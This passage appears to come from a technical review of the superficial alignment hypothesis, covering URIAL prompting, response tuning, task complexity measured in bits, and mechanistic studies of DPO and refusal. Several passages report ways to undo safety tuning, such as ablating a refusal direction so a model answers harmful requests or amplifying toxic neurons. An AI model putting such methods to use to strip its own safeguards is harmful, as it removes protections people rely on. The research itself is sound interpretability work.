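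When a prompted or lightly updated base model matches a tuned model on a test, the result shows that tuning needed to add little to reach that score, though it may have added more. A prompted base model can match a tuned model on one test and fall behind on another, so the strength of the argument that tuning adds little depends on how wide a range of tests was used.

### Three examples in a prompt

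After comparing token ranks, Lin and colleagues introduced a prompt for base models called URIAL. It begins with a system prompt, taken from Llama-2-Chat, that describes the assistant and its duties in general terms. Three example questions with answers follow, about common types of renewable energy, the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits and a closing summary. The answer about torture is a sympathetic refusal with some advice. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every new question.

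They tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores. The plain template marks where the question ends and the answer begins but contains no examples.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
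|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4 itself scored 4.80. With two of the three base models, a page of text did better than the developer's own tuning.

The style of the prompt accounts for much of this. Llama-2-7B scored 3.18 when prompted with ordinary short answers and no system prompt. The URIAL prompt also includes instructions to write well-structured, detailed, engaging and safe answers, which are nearly the same qualities the judges graded. Factuality rose too, from 3.56 with the short answers to 4.16 with URIAL, though a judge may give a fuller answer more credit for accuracy than it deserves. People agreed with the GPT-based judgements in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons, so the scores reflect human preferences, but those preferences mix content with style, as in the LIMA study.

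### Where the prompt falls short

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including GPT-4's. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades the answers to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. All nine base models with URIAL had lower average scores than their official tuned versions.

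| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned model on the first answer only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the same two base models as in the original study. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, URIAL's score for the first answer hardly changed, while the tuned model's score rose by 1.6 points. Either the newer tuning added something that the prompt's three examples cannot, or the newer base model had abilities that the prompt did not bring out.

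The second answers are weak partly because the prompt contains no follow-up questions. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still about a point below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Searching for the three best examples to add raised the same model's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. However, the search chose examples by their effect on MT-Bench, the same benchmark that produced these scores.

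Some of URIAL's apparent success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues always chose the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the Mistral-7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. In one respect this supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the base model needed even less than URIAL's prompt to score well. But the base model's score fell under other settings, while the tuned model's barely changed. Tuning therefore made the model more robust to sampling settings, an effect that can't be detected by testing with one fixed setting.

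Zhao and colleagues also compared putting examples in a prompt with using the same examples as SFT data. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods performed nearly equally on first questions with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Adding examples improved answers to follow-up questions after SFT but made them worse with prompting, although none of the examples included a follow-up question. The two methods can therefore perform similarly on questions like the examples but generalise differently to a new kind of task.

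### Which of the base model's answers survive

A tuned model gives less varied answers than its base model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) investigated whether anything useful is lost as a result. They used 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data. For each question, they sampled five answers from Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each answer was and how much of its content also appeared in an answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

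When base-model answers included content that the chat model left out, they were mostly unhelpful. For example, when asked what to take for a cold, the base model once produced a fragment of structured data with drug names and doses. A single chat answer tended to include the useful points from several base answers. On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. The chat model's answers to these questions averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

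Lake and colleagues also measured coverage by dividing the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words across both. On this measure, a short answer scores low even if a longer chat answer repeats all of it. GPT-4's ratings do not have this flaw and show the same pattern, which makes the finding credible for factual and advisory questions. It is little evidence about stories or metaphors, where having ten different answers is more useful than having one long one.

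They then tried to make the base model reproduce particular chat answers. The most successful prompt contained three of the chat model's answers, each with a summary, followed by a summary of the answer the base model was meant to match. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, compared with an average overlap of 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

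The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter base model can write a chat-style answer when given a summary of what to include. Lake and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that tuning captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour but does not extend it. The experiment does not establish this, because selecting what to include may be a large part of what tuning teaches. It also compares the base model's best of five attempts with an average, which favours the base model.

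### Instruction following without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested response tuning, which trains a base model on answers alone. They used the 1,030 LIMA answers with the instructions deleted, so nothing in the data connected a question to its answer. A judge model then compared the results with those of ordinary instruction tuning on the same examples, using a length-corrected win rate where 50% would mean equal quality.

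| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning can work if the base model already gives the right answer a higher probability than wrong ones but gives all answers a low probability. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of $10^{-12}$, the answer to some other question $10^{-15}$, and a continuation containing another question $10^{-3}$. If training multiplies the probability of everything that looks like an answer by $10^{10}$, the right answer becomes ten times as likely as the continuation and stays a thousand times as likely as the wrong answer. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this ranking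 by comparing the probability of an instruction's own answer with that of an answer to a random other instruction. The Llama-2-7B base model gave the right answer a higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned model did so in 77.4%.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses almost the same training method for the same purpose, and also deletes the marker that introduces the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 when given the three URIAL answers without their questions, close to the 6.95 it scored with complete examples. With only the questions it scored 4.48, worse than with no examples.

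More surprisingly, a model trained only on poems could write a biography or a recipe on request. One trained only on mathematics answered general questions in ordinary prose, though it often ended its answers with the number format of its training data. The exception among these single-task models was the one trained on chess, which replied to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games begin in so few ways.

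They also tried to produce instruction following without any training. They pointed out that agreement on most tokens, as Lin and colleagues had found, does not make the remaining differences simple. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet it could be very hard to work out which of its other moves to change. To test whether the differences are simple for instruction following, they wrote three rules by hand and added the resulting scores to the base model's logits. The rules make the end marker more likely as the answer gets longer, penalise tokens that the answer already contains, and raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by a fixed amount at every position. The lowered tokens include "I", "We" and "Should", which the base model tended to use to begin mistaken refusals.

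Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best single-task model. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. So a very simple change that ignores the question gets a base model to attempt an answer. But the model still loses about three in four comparisons to one tuned on only about a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues describe just one of their three sample answers as really good.

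The base models may have seen instructions and answers during pre-training, which would make these results less remarkable. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B because its developers had not intentionally added such data, and it behaved much like Llama-2-7B. Ordinary web text still contains many questions followed by answers, but learning from such text is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis.

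### Measuring an adaptation in bits

Prompts, small datasets and small updates are hard to compare directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* treats each of them as a computer program and measures its length. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

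$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

If the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a model, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information that the model contains about the task at that score. For example, a program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a good language model to call on, it might need only a few lines.

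In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own, but that a short program can reach a high score on them given a pre-trained model. The researchers found no principled cutoff for "short" or "high", so they plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

A program here is a Python script together with any data it loads. Standard libraries count as part of the machine and cost nothing. The researchers convert each kind of adaptation into bits as follows:

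- **Prompts.** The program stores the prompt in compressed form. Arithmetic coding, a method of lossless compression, can use the language model's own predictions, so that a token with probability $p$ costs about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The cost of a text is therefore its negative log-probability divided by ln 2. A hundred tokens with probability 0.8 each cost 32 bits, while storing the same text as ordinary characters might take 3,000.
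- **Training data.** The program stores compressed examples, decompresses a batch, trains the model on it and continues with the next. It then answers the test questions with the trained model. Examples that the model already finds likely are cheap.
- **Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights. The common LoRA method adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, which takes $r(d_{\mathrm{in}} + d_{\mathrm{out}})$ numbers, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the dimensions of the existing matrix and $r$ is a small whole number called the rank. At 16 bits per number, a rank-one adapter for a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 costs 131,072 bits. A variant also learns how many bits to spend on each number.

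Only the finished program counts. The search that produced it, including failed attempts and the data used to choose between settings, is free.

### What short programs achieve

The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pre-training, before Olmo 3's developers mixed in instruction data. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%.

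Most of those bits are code. The script that runs the base model takes 2,952 bits on its own, so the improvement took about 1,400 more, or 176 bytes. A text that short cannot teach arithmetic, so the model must have learned to solve most of these problems during pre-training. The low starting score may be partly due to format, because a base model can fail a problem by not giving its answer in the expected form or by not stopping after it.

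Translation from English to French gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The best scores on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow precise formatting instructions, required slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, small training sets at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

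Each further gain takes more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, around 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%.

The researchers then compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Much shorter programs were also enough to get near the best score. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, whereas the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. On this account, post-training lets short programs draw out abilities that were already present in the pre-trained model but took much longer programs to reach.

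That comparison needs a large qualification because the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 had used the GSM8K and IFEval training data in post-training, so a further program had little left to add on these two tests. The researchers say this could explain part of the effect. They ran two other tasks as a check, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval.

The lengths for pre-trained models are also upper limits, and some are loose. The researchers give 50 billion bits for SmolLM3's best GSM8K score, the size of a complete new set of weights. But the whole mathematics training set takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. Post-training would still have reduced the length a great deal, but much less than the raw figures imply.

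No procedure can compute the minimum program length for every task, so the experiments can show that a short program exists but cannot rule one out. The researchers also have no good estimate of $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, and have to assume that it is high. There is also no fixed limit for what counts as "short". This version of the hypothesis is therefore hard to refute, though it is much clearer than the original.

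### Scores keep rising with more tuning data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores kept rising with more tuning examples, whereas a few should be enough if tuning taught only format. They ran SFT on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that require several facts. Accuracy $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. If $b$ were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times the data. The curve must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but it had not levelled off after a hundred or a thousand examples.

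They had GPT-4o sort Llama-3-8B's mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly stopped declining after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining. They also compared two versions of this model, one trained on the LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which answer was better, it chose the LIMA version's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K version's in 0.24%. This result undermines much of the earlier support for the hypothesis, because the LIMA and URIAL studies both relied on judgements of this kind.

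Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether SFT can add facts, using 100 news events later than Llama-3-8B's pre-training data. SFT on a direct question about each event raised the base model's score on those questions from 8% to 65%, which could be memorisation. On questions that combined the event with another fact, which were not in the training data, the score rose from 12% to 37%. For a version first trained on multi-step questions about older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%. SFT can therefore teach new knowledge that a model can use in other questions, though this doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning teaches much of it.

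The task-complexity framework includes the target score in its definition of complexity, which addresses the main objection. A short program may reach 72% while 90% takes far more information, so scores can improve steadily with more data even if the first gains need little information. Even the full mathematics set of 395,000 examples takes less than 4 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the terabytes used in pre-training.

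This reply works, but it concedes a lot. Many readers took LIMA to mean that a model needs only a small tuning dataset, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results are strong evidence against that for mathematics and reasoning. The reply holds only for the first part of the improvement, which takes the least data. A reliable mathematics assistant may depend on the later gains, which take more data.

### Training only the output layer

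Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge as what a model can learn by changing only its final output matrix, which turns the hidden state into logits. They froze all the layers of Llama-2 that compute the hidden state and trained only this matrix to match the next-token distribution of Llama-2-Chat. The altered model can restyle its output but cannot combine information from earlier tokens in any new way.

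With the new output matrix, the share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter model answered harmfully fell from 66% to zero, the same as for the chat model. Its reasoning improved less fully, with accuracy on GSM8K rising from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 4.9% using URIAL and 23.0% for the chat model. Across two model sizes, the new matrix recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain on GSM8K and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

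One problem asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model adds up the prices per dozen and ignores the quantities. With the new output matrix, it opens with "To find the total cost" and works out the three subtotals correctly, but then adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model gets the correct total, 694. The structured opening accounts for most of the visible improvement, but the answer is still wrong because of one digit. Chen and colleagues also found that the new matrix brought the KL divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens but reduced it less later in the response.

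Under the task-complexity framework, however, an output matrix is a poor way to look for a short program because it is so large. In Llama-2-7B it has 131 million entries, or about 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each. When the task-complexity researchers trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than their others. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what such a matrix can read out.

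The method does not estimate how much information tuning adds. But Chen and colleagues asked whether tuning changes more than the choice of words at the last step, and their answer still holds. An adaptation that contains few bits can still affect computation throughout the model. A 176-byte prompt, for example, affects the hidden state at every later position and in nearly every layer, so it can change how the model works through a problem, which a new output matrix cannot do.

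### Few bits can have large effects

A short program can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, because its length measures only how much one has to specify, given what the model already contains. For example, one bit is enough to select either "always refuse" or "always comply" as the instruction, and for a model that can do either, that choice determines whether it helps with a dangerous request.

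A short program can change more than style. The 1,400 bits that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% turned wrong or unusable answers into correct ones. They are better described as selecting a way of responding that the model had already learned, and a short program can select content, a method or a policy as easily as a tone of voice. Some styles, however, need a long program. Imitating an obscure author accurately might take many pages of samples, because the model cannot predict that author's writing well.

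Program length also ignores computing time. A short program containing the rules of chess and a training loop can produce a superhuman player through enough self-play. RLVR is similar, since the developers supply only problems, a checker and the training code. By this measure, weeks of reinforcement learning may add few bits, even if the resulting model solves problems that the original almost never solved.

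A low bit count for one task also doesn't show how tuning affected other tasks. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the internal states of base and tuned models and finds only partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The researchers could swap the two models' states for a text from the middle of the network onward without changing the judgement about it. However, at the position where the model answers, some tuned models, including Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, had less of the relevant information available than before tuning.

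## Looking inside the model: hidden states and weights

A tuned model may answer differently because it has learned new facts and methods, or because it uses those it already had in a new way. Researchers can't tell which from output probabilities alone, since either could produce the same ones. If they have the weights, they can also record the model's intermediate computations and alter them to see what changes.

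### Hidden states, directions, probes and interventions

At each token position, the model builds up the hidden state layer by layer, and the output matrix turns the final version into logits. One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, which together add

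$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot h)$$

to the hidden state $h$. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ fires, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero.

A direction is a list with as many numbers as the hidden state, and the dot product of the two measures how far the state extends in that direction. If rude texts tend to have larger dot products with some direction than polite ones, that direction carries information about rudeness. Researchers can search for such a direction by training a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the labels of texts from their hidden states. They can also subtract the average hidden state of one group of texts from that of the other.

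In an activation intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model is running, and the later layers use the changed state. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the state. For example, adding −2 times the direction (1, 0) to the state (3, 1) gives (1, 1). Ablation removes the state's component along the direction, which gives (0, 1) from the same state. Patching replaces all or part of the state with values recorded from another text or another model.

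### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used these tools on GPT-2 medium, an old 24-layer model. Before any preference training, they located toxicity in the model. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden states, using about 560,000 online comments, and it classified comments as toxic or harmless with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe. These neurons most strongly promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms.

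To check that the vectors caused toxic output, the researchers subtracted them from the last hidden state while GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's value vector lowered it to 0.305.

The researchers then applied DPO. Each preference pair contained two continuations of a Wikipedia sentence, an ordinary one from GPT-2 and a toxic one from a version steered with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

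The toxic value vectors were still present after training. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, so its direction had barely changed, but the toxic neurons fired less. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the hidden state, away from the region where these neurons fire.

Suppose a toxic neuron has the key vector (1, 0) and receives a hidden state of (0.5, 2). The dot product is 0.5, and GPT-2's version of $\phi$ gives an activation of 0.35. If earlier layers shift the state to (−0.2, 2), the activation drops to −0.08. The neuron stops promoting toxic words, although its weights have not changed.

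Lee and colleagues traced much of this shift to earlier neurons that were not firing. In GPT-2, these neurons usually have slightly negative activations, not exactly zero, so small changes to many of their value vectors can add up. For example, if a thousand of them have activations of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by 0.007 along the first coordinate, the hidden state moves by −0.7 along that coordinate.

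Finally, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, which would help explain why people can undo safety training so easily.

Multiplying a vector by ten never changes the sign of a dot product, so by their own formula the last step does not enlarge the region where the toxic neurons fire, although they say it does. More likely, some hidden states still triggered these neurons a little after DPO, and the multiplication made that activation about ten times as strong. The test does show that the toxic vectors still work, but it would be more convincing alongside the same change to the original GPT-2, which might also become more toxic.

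### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this change should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

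| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLPs. After DPO, 52 to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before and the others contributed more, so the net reduction was modest.

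Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or negative. Patching all four groups matched or beat DPO in two models and came close in the others. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the groups contain every neuron whose toxic contribution fell, which is more than half the network, and exclude every neuron whose contribution rose.

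The original study's broader conclusion also holds in the newer models, where DPO barely rotated the value vectors and so left the toxic components in place. Its narrower claim, that avoiding a few of these components explains most of the improvement, does not hold. Both studies cover only toxicity, a narrow behaviour with an obvious vocabulary, and both used artificial pairs for training. Training on ordinary preference data may work differently.

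### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared existing models instead of training their own. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the official tuned version of each, and versions tuned with SFT alone. They added other models for some tests.

To find where a model stores facts, researchers had it judge a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". The results form a map of the layers and positions that affect the answer. For Llama, the maps of the base and official tuned models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven datasets. The researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, which would hide small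 differences, but the main locations stayed the same.

Hidden states patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but those patched in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that tuning kept the old representations of facts and also developed new ones.

In one test, tuning caused almost no change in how models represent truthfulness. The test used a direction computed by subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. Probes built from the Llama base model classified the tuned models' hidden states about as accurately as the tuned models' own probes did, with differences of less than four percentage points on all six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to a tuned model's hidden states also switched its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

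Refusal was different. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they removed the direction on harmful requests, added it on harmless ones, and counted the replies that opened with phrases such as "I can't".

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
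|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the final model, but adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which directions from tuned models caused refusals in base models. The base model's later layers could therefore already turn a suitable hidden state into a refusal. Tuning seems to have changed which requests lead to such a state, though it may have changed the later layers too.

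The researchers also looked for the source of tuned models' overconfidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, make a model more or less certain without changing how it ranks possible next tokens, much as temperature does. Base and tuned models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so neither the set of neurons nor their weights explains the difference in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the same neurons fire more strongly after tuning.

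### Features specific to a chat model

Tests like these only cover concepts that someone thought to look for. A crosscoder, which searches more widely, is a small network trained to reconstruct the hidden states of a base and a tuned model from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a single activation for a given text but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model.

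In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the usual way of training crosscoders overstates how many features are specific to the chat model. It penalises the length of each feature's direction, which can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the feature is only weaker there. The crosscoder may also represent one concept with different features in the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, the usual method found 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but a direct check showed that most of them were also present in the base model.

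A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, instead of using the penalty, largely avoided these errors. Its chat-specific features were also easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false claims by the user, requests for harmful instructions or stereotypes about a group.

To test whether the features matter, the researchers took the base model's hidden state from the middle layer, added features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distributions and the real chat model's. Adding all the features reduced it by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over an early stretch of nine tokens. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced it by 50%, and the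 other half by only 6%.

About 40% of the chat-specific features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers used the chat model's hidden states at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, the outputs matched the chat model's at least as well as when they used the most chat-specific half of the features instead. Much of what makes a response chat-like is therefore already in the hidden states at these markers, before the model writes the first word.

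The crosscoder captured later text less well. Over whole responses, the part of the hidden states it failed to reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behaviour as the part it reconstructed. Also, half of the network in these experiments came from the chat model, so the results do not show that a few features can turn a base model into an assistant.

Minder and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that now becomes active on different texts. This weakens the case that tuning builds new computation. The failed transfers in Du and colleagues' experiment are also uncertain evidence for it. The Gemma chat model's hidden states were generally larger than the base model's, and if the same is true of Llama, some transfers may have failed because of this difference in scale. Retraining only Llama-2's output matrix recovered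 just over half of the chat model's gain in arithmetic, which is stronger evidence that tuning changes computation inside the network. But the deeper changes may only have connected existing parts differently, rather than created anything new.

### Does DPO add one fixed vector?

If tuning mostly redirects what a model already has, its effect might be summarised as a single push. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) describe DPO this way in *MetaSteer*, crediting the account to earlier work. Training on a pair of single tokens, such as "No" and "Never", pushes the final hidden state along the difference between their output vectors. If every pair used the same two tokens, every prompt's hidden state would be pushed in the same direction.

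For whole responses, this holds exactly only at the position where the preferred and rejected responses first diverge. Real preference pairs also involve different tokens, so using one direction for all examples requires a further approximation. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train adapters whose effect can vary with the context. The resulting shifts in hidden states lined up better with a fixed steering vector for some concepts than for others. A single vector may therefore describe training against swearing reasonably well but training on general helpfulness badly.

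Experiments that used reinforcement learning rather than DPO offer some support for the idea. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that one trained vector recovered most of the gain from RLVR when the researchers added it at a low or middle layer, but less when they added it near the output. Adding the vector early leaves many later layers that can respond to it in ways that suit the context, so a simple change can have complex effects.

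A fixed steering vector differs from a low-rank weight update, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, explains how the two are related. A rank-one update has the form $b\,a^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors, so it adds $b$ multiplied by the input's dot product with $a$. If that dot product is 2, the update adds $2b$, and if it is zero, the update adds nothing. A steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input is.

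### Weight updates have a few strong directions and a long tail

Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. Whether the change counts as low-rank depends on the measure. Suppose one singular value is 10 and a hundred others are 1. Counting the pieces whose singular value is at least 1% of the largest gives 101. Stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square, gives 2.

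*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares such measures with their values for random matrices. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and its last column gives the strongest piece's share of the sum of squares.

| Update | Pieces above 1% of the largest | Share of strongest piece |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.3% | 4.2% |
| DPO | 96.6% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 5.7% |
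| Training on scrambled text | 94.1% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 0.6% |

DPO's update is far more concentrated than noise, but its strongest component still accounts for less than 6% of the total. Concentration also doesn't indicate alignment. Swapping half of the preference labels removed any consistent preference to learn but gave almost the same figures, and training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update.

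*GRRR* (2026) finds that SFT and reinforcement learning barely change the singular values of the complete weight matrices, and that one DPO stage for Qwen2.5-7B changed them by about 0.01%. But stable singular values do not mean that a model works as it did before. Altaf shows that a related measure, effective rank, hardly moves even after a random update that cuts a model's score on grade-school mathematics from 60% to 5%.

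A more direct approach is to split an update into pieces and test them separately. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained two adapters with DPO, one mainly on quick tasks and the other on tasks that need several steps. Each adapter still visibly changed the model's behaviour when only its 16 strongest pieces were kept. The remaining pieces alone left the model close to its starting point. When the researchers combined the strong pieces from one adapter with the weak ones from the other, the model behaved more like it did with the adapter that supplied the strong pieces.

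But training with only the strong directions did not reproduce the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. The weak directions seem to matter for learning and for performance across a range of tasks, even if they do little by themselves. The adapters in the main training run also had a rank of at most 64, so the experiments can't show how concentrated an unrestricted update would be. An older claim that alignment is low-rank has much less evidence behind it. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used 80 preference pairs and one pair of 1-billion-parameter models, and describes the tuned model as a product of SFT.

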